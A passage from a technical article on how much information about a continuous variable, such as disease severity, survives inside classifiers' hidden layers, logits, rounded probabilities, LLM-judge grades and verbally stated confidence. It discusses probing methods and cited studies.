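Replacing a single tanh unit's activation with its sign would preserve the class but destroy all information about position within it. A wide layer may keep some of that information, because its units can change sign at different values of x. For example, the signs of ten units that switch at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 locate x to within 0.1. Göring and colleagues tested only classification, so their result shows that the sizes of the activations add little class information, but not how much position information the signs contain.

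They also trained networks with a penalty that made the sign patterns of same-class images less alike. Training accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on new images fell sharply. Some similarity within a class therefore seems to help a network generalise, though full collapse is not necessary.

The results suggest that near-complete collapse is most likely after long training on an easy task. None of these tests used a continuous scale such as disease severity, so they show how much variation remains inside a class but not whether that variation follows x.

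### From variance to bits

Within-class variance also helps explain the compression that researchers reported in the information bottleneck debate. The information that a layer carries about the input splits into two parts:

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

A hidden layer's information about its input has two parts. The first is information about the class. The second is what the layer encodes about the input once the class is known, which includes position inside the category, lighting, camera angle and everything else that varies within the class.

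If a layer has d units, each with independent normal noise of variance σ², the second part cannot exceed

(d/2) log₂(1 + V/(dσ²)) bits,

where V is the total within-class variance before the noise, Tr(Σ_W). The limit follows from the fact that a normal distribution has the largest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. As V shrinks towards zero at a fixed noise level, so does the second part, and only class information remains. This is the state that the bottleneck theory describes as ideal.

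If a unit has noise of 0.05 and its activation before the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a class, the unit carries at most 1.16 bits about the input beyond the class. If that standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the limit falls to 0.03 bits. Reducing the noise to 0.001 then raises the limit to 3.3 bits without changing the activations before the noise.

This fits what Goldfeld and colleagues found in noisy networks, where information about the input fell when the representations clustered. But the formula gives only an upper limit, because a large variance within a class might come from the lighting and contain no information about severity.

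### Compression and deletion

Compression shrinks the differences inside a category. It often also deletes them, meaning they can no longer be recovered, but how much compression that takes depends on the noise, the numerical precision and what the observer can read.

When the output is noisy, an observer can sometimes recover a small difference between inputs by averaging many readings. In the tanh unit with k = 10, an observer would need about 550,000 readings of each input, all with fresh noise, to distinguish two inputs 0.01 apart near x = 0.9 as reliably as one reading of each allows at the boundary. A single pass through a network gives only one reading. A larger weight in the next layer doesn't help, because it increases the noise by the same factor as the difference.

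In a network without noise, a later layer can enlarge a small difference until it is useful, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to preserve that difference. In Zhu and colleagues' digit classifier, the typical within-class distance was less than a thousandth of the length of the class mean. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can represent much smaller differences, but storing each activation with only 256 levels to save space would probably erase many of them.

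The observer also needs access to the part of the representation that preserves differences inside the category. In the two-unit example, anyone who reads the second unit can see where an input lies inside its category. But an output layer that uses only the first unit will give every "high" input the same score, although the layer before it still contains the exact value of x.

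## What can still be read from a hidden layer

If an output layer uses only one of two hidden units, the other unit can still contain information about severity that is missing from the output. To test whether a hidden layer contains information about x, researchers train a small second model, called a probe, to predict x from the layer's activations. The probe's prediction error is easier to interpret than a measurement in bits, which changes with the width of the bins.

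### How to probe for severity

Suppose a hospital has photographs of babies' eyes that experts have rated on a fine scale. A researcher passes each photograph through the trained classifier, keeping its weights frozen, and stores the activations of every layer. For each layer, the researcher fits a regression on some of the babies to predict the rating from the activations, then measures its error on the others. All photographs of one baby must go on the same side of this split, or the regression could do well by using features that identify the baby.

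If a layer has 2,000 units but only a few hundred photographs have fine ratings, ordinary linear regression can fit the training ratings perfectly, whatever they are. Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by penalising large weights.

The usual score is the share of the variance of x that the probe explains on new cases,

R² = 1 - (mean squared error)/(variance of x).

When x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the categories are split at 0.5, a probe that recovers only the category predicts x with an R² of 0.75. Within each category, its prediction is constant, so it explains none of the variance there.

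The remedy is to calculate R² separately in each category, using the variance of x inside that category. With K equally wide categories and the same average error in each, the two figures are related by

R² inside a category = 1 - K²(1 - pooled R²).

A pooled R² of 0.90 therefore means 0.60 inside each of two categories, but only 0.10 inside each of three.

The table applies a linear probe to the noiseless unit tanh(k(x-0.5)), with the boundary at 0.5 and unlimited data.

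| Weight k | Linear probe, pooled R² | Linear probe, R² inside each category | Probe that inverts the curve, R² inside each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1 |

At k = 100 the pooled figure still looks good, although the linear probe recovers almost nothing about x beyond its category. The last column, which assumes exact arithmetic, shows that the layer still contains x, but in a nonlinear form.

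### Usable information

The linear probe and the inverting probe get different results from the same activations, so a measure of what each can read has to depend on the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a measure. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, such as all linear ones. Each rule f takes a representation T and returns a probability distribution for x. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any of these rules can achieve:

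H_V(x|T) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of -log f[T](x).

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with an observer who receives nothing (∅):

I_V(T→x) = H_V(x|∅) - H_V(x|T).

The definition requires that the observer can always choose to ignore T, so usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of variance ½, it equals the R² of the best linear regression multiplied by the variance of x. A linear probe therefore measures usable information, within the limits of its training data.

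Mutual information can't rise from one layer to the next, but usable information can, because a layer can put existing information into a form that a limited observer can read. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. If a later layer undid the tanh curve at k = 10, for example, the linear probe's R² inside each category would rise from 0.51 to 1.

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) estimates how many neurons a linear reader would need to predict a variable to a chosen accuracy. In recordings from macaque monkeys, an object's size and its horizontal and vertical location were also easier to read from a middle visual area than from the image's pixels, and easier still from a later area.

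There is also a version for what a representation adds to something the observer already knows, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information. If the observer already knows the category Y, it is

I_V(T→x|Y) = H_V(x|Y) - H_V(x|T,Y).

The score for a linear probe fitted separately in each category is its reduction in squared error compared with always guessing the category's average. The score is zero for a representation that reveals only the category.

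### How strong should a probe be?

A powerful probe can find information that is hard to decode, but it can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation loses no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's high accuracy is then little evidence of how the network has organised the information.

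They measured the problem in the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

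Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that had seemed highly selective by other measures scored 74 per cent on a control task with random labels. The paper argues that the probe may not be solely responsible for such a score, because a representation that identifies each word already contains the information the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations,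 a measure that also accounts for the effort of learning the probe.

Researchers still disagree about how expressive a probe should be. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) describe the two sides in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Alain and Bengio favoured linear probes, so that a probe's success reflects the representation, while Pimentel and colleagues favoured the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer.

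The choice of probe depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know whether severity survives anywhere in the network should use the strongest probe its data can support. A linear probe is better for finding out what the next layer can easily use, since that layer also begins with weighted sums.

### Controls for a continuous variable

For a classifier, the most useful control is to shuffle the values of x among inputs of the same category and retrain the probe. In the uniform example, a probe trained on the shuffled values can still learn the two category averages, so it reaches a pooled R² of at most 0.75. If the probe trained on the real values scores higher, the excess comes from information about where x lies within each category.

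*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same design with language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, copied into another run of the model, will lead to the right answer. States from earlier positions in a chain of reasoning do so more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions.

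*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested whether wider probes find more information by training probes of increasing width to predict how much of a robot's task remained, using both the true values and shuffled ones. Better predictions from a wider probe are evidence of extra information only if the improvement is larger on the true values than on the shuffled ones.

An untrained network provides a different comparison. Its layers still mix the input in many ways, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) warns that a probe can recover parts of any variable from such a random mixture. The raw pixels provide another baseline, since a variable such as brightness may be easy to read directly from them.

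| Comparison | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random or shuffled values | How much can the probe learn without help from the representation? |
| Values shuffled inside each category | Does the probe read more than the category? |
| Untrained network of the same design | Did training make x easier or harder to read? |
| Raw pixels | Is x easier or harder to read from this layer than from the image? |

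None of these comparisons shows which feature of the image the probe relies on. If doctors photographed the sickest babies with a different camera, a probe could predict severity from the colour of the picture. The layer would carry information about severity in that hospital, but the probe would fail in a hospital that used the same camera for every baby.

A probe can also reach a high R² for x when x doesn't dominate the layer. In one layer of the transformer studied in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, a probe could read a variable almost perfectly although the variable accounted for less than about 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. *IRIS* (2026) reports a similar result for several vision transformers, a type of image network, that were shown striped patterns. A ridge regression recovered the angle of the stripes with a score above 95 per cent in every layer tested, including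 layers where the angle no longer determined which images had similar representations. Measures of within-class collapse, which compare variances, can therefore miss a variable that a linear probe reads easily.

### What a classifier keeps without being asked

No 2025 or 2026 study seems to clearly decode a continuous property of an object from a network trained only on categories and report the error inside each category. The closest experiment appeared in December 2024. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used computer graphics to make images of objects from 117 categories, each object with a random location, distance and rotation against a random background. They knew these values exactly because they had generated the images.

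In one study, researchers trained convolutional networks to name an object's category, varying the object's location more for some networks than for others. They then tested how well a linear probe could read location from each layer. In the last two layers, the probe read location less well from the networks trained with more variation, as one might expect if they had learned to ignore it. In the middle layers, it read location better from those same networks, although the training labels didn't include location.

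Location in these images is unrelated to category, so a probe can't get a high pooled score by learning the category. That makes the result easier to interpret than a pooled score for severity, but the result may not hold for severity. The categories of an eye disease are ranges of severity, so training directly rewards the network for representing some information about severity.

Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, found information of this kind in networks that process an image in four steps and feed results from later layers back to earlier ones. The networks sorted digits and items of clothing, shown among scrambled fragments of other objects, into 20 categories with 81 per cent accuracy. Linear probes also recovered the object's location, orientation and size, each of which had two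 possible values. The probes' average accuracy rose from 65 per cent at the first step to 85 per cent at the last, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe may read information that the rest of the network ignores. To test whether a network used information about an object's location, Thorat and colleagues took the feedback it produced for an image with the object in a different place and inserted it while the network was processing the original image. As a control, they altered the network's signals by the same amount, but in a way that did not consistently indicate a wrong location. If the misleading feedback lowered accuracy more than the control did, the network was using the location information.

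Misleading feedback about location did more damage than the control when it went to the input at the third and fourth steps, where feedback removed most of the clutter from the image. Orientation and size also mattered in the feedback to the convolutional layers. Probes could read all of these properties and the category in the last hidden layer, but none of them mattered in the connections within that layer. Removing those connections did not reduce accuracy.

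*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that a simpler test, deleting the one direction that the probe reads and checking whether the network still works, doesn't show whether the network needs the information. Suppose that two units both carry x and the probe relies on the first. Deleting the first unit leaves the second, which the network or a newly fitted probe could still use.

Information that the classifier ignores may still be valuable to someone who wants to recover severity. For example, a hospital can attach its own severity model to a hidden layer even if the classifier never uses the differences within a category.

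### Reconstructing the whole image

A probe for x requires inputs with known values of x. Without these values, we can still try to reconstruct the input from the layer's activations, which also shows what kinds of detail the layer keeps.

In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) trained a separate image generator for each layer of a classifier. The generator takes the layer's activations and produces an image pixel by pixel, with each pixel depending on those already drawn. Running it several times gives several images that could have produced the same activations. The layer keeps the features that stay constant across these images, and the generator could not recover those that vary.

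The generator also assigns a probability p(X|T) to the true image X given the activations T. This yields a lower limit on the information that the layer carries about the input:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + the average of log p(X|T).

A better generator would raise the limit. H(X) is the same for every layer, so Nash and colleagues could compare layers without knowing it.

The experiments used three collections of images: handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The classifiers had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 256 units, and reached accuracies of 99.6, 93.3 and 81.6 per cent respectively. Images generated from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Those generated from the second layer kept the locations, styles and colours of the objects but varied in fine detail. Those from the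 third varied much more, especially for the animals and vehicles, but kept the colours, textures and general structure of the objects. Handwritten digits stayed recognisably similar to the originals even when the generator was given only the logits.

The information limit fell most between the first two layers, although the images looked almost unchanged. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how many bits fine pixel detail takes up. A layer can therefore lose a lot of information about an image while keeping most of what a doctor would care about.

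Their test of global pooling shows the loss of one specific variable, the location of a digit in an image. Global pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response and discards where in the image it occurred. The researchers used randomly shifted, rotated and stretched digits. Images generated from the network with global pooling kept the digit's style and rotation but not its location, while those from the network without pooling kept all three. The estimated difference in information was only about 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits, and the pooled network was slightly more accurate (98.9 against 98.7 per cent).

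Nash and colleagues also found that the limit rose and then fell during training on handwritten digits. They took this as support for the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported. But the generator can't use all the information in a layer, so the fall could mean that the details had become harder to use.

### Recoverability one layer at a time

When a reconstruction from a deep layer is poor, any of the layers before it could be responsible. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore tested how well each convolutional layer's input could be recovered from its output in nine networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they took one small patch of the layer's input from each of 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output, and measured R² on patches from 8,000 other images.

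For filters wider than one pixel, recoverability in seven of the networks fell from near 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

Much of the pattern follows from how much a layer has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions that hold 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input and divided that count by the number of output channels. Higher ratios went with lower recoverability in every network. Four ResNet50 layers with identical dimensions had ratios of 3.5, 6.8, 6.9 and 7.6, with corresponding recoverabilities of 0.85, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.38.

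Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones. Averaged over layers, training lowered recoverability in 10 of 13 networks (the nine plus four trained on smaller photographs). The average effect ranged from -0.10 to +0.04. In four networks it was within 0.01 of zero, which they regard as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder. Most of the loss in these layers therefore comes from their design and input, and training a layer's own weights adds little.

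A late layer can score high by keeping nearly all of its input, even if earlier layers have simplified that input so much that the original image can't be recovered. In a network called VGG16, the last convolutional layer scored 0.98 after training on 10 categories of small photographs and 0.75 after training on 100. Averaged over all the layers, the gap between the two versions was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones, which suggests the gap comes from the input each layer receives rather than the layer's own weights.

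Stronger decoders recovered more from the layers that squeeze their input, so these scores are lower limits on what can be recovered. Two checks set in advance failed, because scores had stopped improving with wider decoders at too few layers, and too many decoders scored above the permitted level on shuffled targets. However, replacing the linear decoder with the widest one changed whether trained or random weights did better in only 2 of 20 comparisons.

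R² also gives the most weight to whatever varies most. In an eye photograph that may be overall brightness, while the thin vessels that indicate disease account for little of the variance. Spiridonov and colleagues compared R² with the exact information, which they could calculate for tiny black-and-white patches. When they paired encoders trained on a task with random ones, the encoder with the higher R² from a linear decoder was the more informative one in only 68 per cent of pairs, against 90 per cent with the best possible decoder. A linear decoder is thus least reliable for comparing a trained network with an untrained baseline.

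### When a probe fails

If a probe predicts x inside a category on new cases, the layer must still carry information about x there, because no calculation on the activations could have created it. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. At k = 100, for example, the linear probe explains only 6 per cent of the variance in x inside each category, even though the activation determines x exactly.

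When a probe fails, a researcher can try more data or a more flexible probe. The more flexible probe may overfit and do worse on new cases, and its failure still wouldn't prove that the information is gone. Proving a loss requires examining the network itself. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same steep unit gives exactly the same activation for every x above about 0.59, so no probe could tell those inputs apart.

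Researchers could run such a test on the plain classifier from the retinopathy study, which gave scores near 0 to most eyes that experts had rated 1, 2 or 3. They could train a probe on its last hidden layer using only these eyes. If the probe ordered new eyes correctly, that layer would still contain the differences between them, and a hospital could recover those differences without retraining the classifier. If the probe failed, the researchers could try the same kind of probe on earlier layers and on the pixels. If it worked on an early layer but not on a later one, the differences would have become hard for that kind of probe to read somewhere between the two, though a different kind might still find them in the later layer.

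## From logits to one label: what each step removes

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't attach a probe to its hidden layers. It receives a label, perhaps with a confidence, and sometimes the probabilities of all the classes. The program computes logits from the last hidden layer, turns them into probabilities, rounds them and picks the class with the largest one as the label. Each step can remove position information. In the sharp example, most of the loss comes from rounding the output of a very steep curve.

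### Softmax and rounding

Softmax itself removes very little. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so logits of 6, 8 and 7 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, 3 and 2. The constant is all that disappears. Anyone who has the exact probabilities can recover the difference between any two logits:

oᵢ - oⱼ = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ).

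Softmax squeezes large differences between logits into a tiny range of probabilities. In the sharp example, the network produces a single logit, z = 100(x-0.5), which is 6 at x = 0.56 and 49 at x = 0.99. The score is 0.9975 at the first point and about 5×10⁻²² short of 1 at the second, so a rise of 43 in the logit raises the score by only 0.0025. At the boundary, a rise of 0.01 in the logit has the same effect.

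Both scores print as 1.00. A score prints as 1.00 when it is at least 0.995, so z must be at least ln(0.995/0.005), or 5.29, and x at least 0.553. By symmetry, inputs below 0.447 print as 0.00, so 89 per cent of all inputs print as one of these two values. Each extra decimal place moves the limits outwards by only about 0.023. With four decimals, 80 per cent of inputs still print as 0.0000 or 1.0000.

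At every x above about 0.67, 32-bit rounding turns the probability of "high" into exactly 1, as it did the steep tanh unit's activation. The probability of "low" at x = 0.99 is about 5×10⁻²², but the same format can store it accurately because it keeps roughly the same relative precision for very small numbers as for large ones. A program therefore keeps the input's position if it saves both softmax probabilities. If it saves only the probability of "high" and later subtracts it from 1, it gets zero for all these inputs.

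### Counting the bits in each output

As with the binned activations, the amount of information each kind of output keeps about x is the entropy of that output. To compute it, we find the share of inputs that produces each printed value, multiply each share by log₂(1/share), and add the results.

In the sharp example, 0.00 and 1.00 each cover a share of 0.447 and contribute 0.52 bits. The 99 values in between together cover the remaining 0.106 and contribute 0.96 bits, for a total of 2.0 bits.

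In the gradual example, a well-trained network's score matches Q and runs from 0.007 to 0.993, so it rounds to one of the 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99. The value 0.50 covers inputs from 0.498 to 0.502, while 0.99 covers inputs from 0.918 to 1. The rounded score carries 5.9 bits, not far below the 6.6 bits it would carry if all 99 values were equally common.

| Output | Bits about x, gradual | Bits about x, sharp |
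|---|---|---|
| Logit, two decimals | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Probability of "high", two decimals | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Probability of "high", one decimal | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Confidence without the label, two decimals | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Label alone | 1 | 1 |

The sharp network's logit carries more bits than the gradual network's because its steeper line spreads the same inputs over a range ten times as wide. After softmax and rounding, the gradual network's output carries more. The confidence carries one bit less than the probability of "high" because it takes the same values on both sides of the boundary. In the gradual example, a confidence of 0.73 could mean x = 0.4 or x = 0.6, and the label supplies the missing bit by showing which side x is on.

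The output therefore keeps more information about x when the target is gradual than when it is sharp. When the category changes abruptly, the network can fit its labels using only zeros and ones, and the better it fits them, the less information about x its output carries. If further training made the sharp curve ten times steeper, the two-decimal score would carry 1.1 bits instead of 2.0.

Someone with access to the logits can undo the flattening by dividing them by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 10, the sharp network's score becomes s(10(x-0.5)), which carries 5.9 bits when printed to two decimals. But the score no longer estimates the class probability well. At x = 0.6 it is 0.73, although every input there is "high". A user who wants both a probability and a position on the scale is better off with two separate numbers.

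The label and the confidence together determine every class's probability when there are two classes, but not when there are three or more. This is why the label and confidence could not show which of two pre-plus eyes was closer to plus.

### What researchers have recovered from logits

A large network's logits can also contain information irrelevant to the choice of class. Nash and colleagues had already found that handwritten digits stay recognisable when a generator reconstructs them from the logits alone. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did the same with photographs in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, training image generators on the logits of three ImageNet classifiers. For each photograph, the generator had to produce a natural-looking 64-by-64-pixel image that fitted the logits.

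The reconstructions kept colours, textures, backgrounds and the general look of the object, but lost the exact position and number of objects and whether the picture faced left or right. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that position and direction may disappear because programmers shift and mirror the training photographs. Reconstructions of misclassified photographs were about as good as the others, so the logits had kept visual detail even where the label was wrong.

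The reconstructions may look more accurate than they are, because a generator trained to produce natural images can fill gaps with plausible detail. The researchers tested this by passing the reconstructions back through the classifier. Even when the network with the best reconstructions had classified the original photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class only 54 per cent of the time.

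That network was robust, meaning it was trained to resist small changes to an image that are designed to cause errors. Four people compared its reconstructions with those from an ordinary network of the same design, and judged the robust network's closer to the original in 76.5 per cent of comparisons.

Teterwak and colleagues also changed the brightness of photographs given to the robust network and looked for the constant that, when added to all the logits, best restored their original values. The constant rose steadily with brightness. Training hadn't rewarded this, because softmax cancels the constant and so the loss doesn't depend on it. Someone with the robust network's logits could therefore estimate brightness partly from a quantity that the probabilities don't contain. In the ordinary network the relationship was much weaker, and the constant rose and then fell.

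The best source of numbers on how much information survives each stage is *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, which are vision-language models that answer questions about images in words. They asked each model whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was in an image, and told it to reply in one word. The images were 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, plus a collection of ordinary photographs. They also added blur or random noise at different strengths, which often changed a correct "Yes" to "No".

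A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that would make no sense as an answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states and on different-sized sets of final logits. The table shows the probes' two errors and two accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B on the computer-generated scenes.

| What the probe sees | Error in noise level | Accuracy, object's colour | Accuracy, object's size | Error in number of other objects |
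|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 500 to 600 logits | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Top 70 or so logits | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Top two logits | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |

The noise level is the closest thing here to an underlying variable, because it varies by degrees and pushes the answer from one category to the other. The hidden layer preserves it almost perfectly. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' results, a probe given only the top two logits reduced the baseline error by less than a quarter for all three models. On the photographs, the error for noise across the whole image was 0.62 to 0.89 of the baseline. These results don't support the paper's claim that the top two logits can still be used to recover the noise level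 with high accuracy.

One likely reason is that half the questions were about objects not in the scene. The correct answer to these is "No" at every noise level, so a confident "No" is weak evidence of noise.

Including the logits for 10 to 13 other spellings of the same two answers, such as "YES" and "no", reduced the error in Qwen's noise level from 0.78 to 0.10. In the other two models, the error fell from 0.77 to 0.39 in one and 0.21 in the other. A program that combined these spellings into one probability of "yes" would delete most of this information.

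The larger sets of logits also revealed properties that the question had not mentioned. A probe could often recover a sphere's size when the question gave only its colour. Probes recovered properties named in the question more accurately, and information about the other objects in the scene was lost faster. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk, because many companies show users the top 20 logits. With all but 20 hidden, the accuracy for colour in Qwen fell from 0.85 to 0.48, still well above the 0.12 expected from guessing. Probes beat guessing with as few as 100 training questions.

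A classifier for eye disease may not reveal as much. With three categories, it has only three logits, so it is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the rows above it. But its categories divide up severity itself, so its logits can be expected to vary with x.

### The smaller probabilities

Researchers have long trained other networks on the probabilities of the losing classes. In knowledge distillation, the subject of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the first such work was on image classification and used soft labels made by applying softmax to the teacher's logits.

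The usual explanation for this benefit is that the smaller probabilities show which classes resemble each other. If a teacher gives one pre-plus eye a 0.24 probability of plus and another 0.09, the student receives different targets for two eyes with the same hard label. A higher temperature makes such differences larger and easier to learn from.

Label smoothing also produces soft labels, but without a teacher. It takes a small share of each hard label, often 10 per cent, and spreads it equally over all the classes. With three classes, "plus" changes from (0, 0, 1) to about (0.03, 0.03, 0.93). Every plus eye still has the same target, however severe the disease. In the sharp example, the target for every "high" input would become 0.95. A network that matched it exactly would output 0.95 at both x = 0.56 and x = 0.99, so its confidence would be less extreme but carry no more information about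 x.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reported that smoothing brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy but makes the network a worse teacher for distillation. That fits the idea that smoothing removes similarity information from the smaller probabilities. Later studies, which *MaxSup* (2025) summarises, partly confirm it. Kornblith and colleagues found that smoothing packs each class's representations more tightly and makes them less useful for other tasks. But Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that a teacher trained with smoothing can noticeably improve distillation if the temperature is low.

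Some of the benefit of distillation may also come from having less extreme targets, which makes its success weaker evidence that similarity information helps the student. *MaxSup* cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that label smoothing can approximate the effect of a teacher, although a smoothed label contains no information about which classes are alike. The survey likewise compares distillation from logits to label smoothing, as a way to stop the student from overfitting.

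Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that the smaller probabilities carry real information, which could explain why students pick up a teacher's biases, since a student that matches the teacher's whole output also learns any irrelevant properties it contains. They did not train any students to test this.

### Averaging a judge's grades

Developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers, say from 1 to 9. Before it prints a grade, the grading model assigns a probability to each of the nine grades. Developers usually keep only the most likely one, which is the same as keeping only a classifier's top class.

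The alternative is to average the grades, weighted by their probabilities, as in severity scores for medical images. This average can differ between two answers that both receive a 6, if one has the rest of its probability on higher grades and the other has it on lower grades.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the average grade with using the most likely grade on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They tested four judges, all released in 2024, and several ways of asking for a judgement. The average agreed with people more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded answers separately without reasoning first, using the average raised accuracy on the larger benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 72.2 to 79.3 per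 cent.

Most of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17 per cent of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72 per cent of those. The benchmark counts a tie as half right, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 - 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0.

Even with 99 grades instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied in 20 per cent of pairs. Rounding the average to the nearest grade produced ties in 16 per cent of pairs with 9 grades, but only 3 per cent with 99. The most likely grade can stay the same while the probabilities around it change, so extra grades help only if the method uses those probabilities.

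Asking a judge model to explain its reasoning before it grades also removes information. This reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's grades from 10 to 4 per cent of the scale, apparently because the model commits to one line of reasoning first. When judges gave scores and the researchers took the average, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, smaller models were less accurate without it when they had to name the better of two answers without scoring them. The study tried only one style of reasoning prompt for each way of asking.

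*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines a different problem, in which a judge's separate grades contradict its direct comparisons. The judge may grade answer A higher than answer B but choose B when it compares the two. With ordinary grades from 1 to 5, the grades and comparisons from the judge Llama-3.1-70B disagreed in 23.3 per cent of pairs. Taking the average grade reduced this to 17.1 per cent, and using a 100-point scale without the average reduced it to 17.9 per cent. Doing both reduced it to 14.9 per cent.

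Part of this improvement comes from how contradictions are defined. A pair counts as contradictory if the judge gives both answers the same grade but picks one in a direct comparison, and averaged grades are rarely equal. The gain in accuracy was smaller. On the five-point scale, the new method came closer than ordinary grading to a human-checked grade in 45 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the judge, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

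### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial language models don't reveal any probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) measures how finely these numbers distinguish cases. It tests nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions and analyses 25 combinations of model and question set.

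The models used very few confidence levels. Half of the combinations produced six or fewer, and none produced more than 13. In the median combination, 58 per cent of the questions shared a single level. A confidence score with six levels, one of which covers 58 per cent of cases, can carry at most about 2 bits of information. A company that wants to automate the most confident 70 per cent of decisions and send the rest to staff may also find that no threshold selects that share.

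The few levels were still useful for ranking cases. Sun and colleagues converted each answer into a probability of "yes", so a "no" with a confidence of 0.95 became 0.05. For the stronger models, these probabilities separated the true "yes" cases from the "no" cases well. A score can therefore carry much of the information about class but very little about how cases with the same answer differ.

When Sun and colleagues asked for more digits, to three decimal places, the models ranked cases less accurately in all six combinations tested. In one of them, the standard measure of ranking fell from 0.936 to 0.580. The extra digits appear to have been mostly noise.

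Two of the nine models revealed the probabilities of their "yes" and "no" tokens, and these showed the same flattening as the sharp example. Confidence was above 0.99 in 65–94 per cent of cases, and many confidence values became identical when rounded to four decimals. Sun and colleagues divided the logits by temperatures between 1.9 and 6.8 to spread the probabilities out. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of cases that a user could automate with an error rate of at most 5 per cent from 0–5 per cent to 63–75 per cent.

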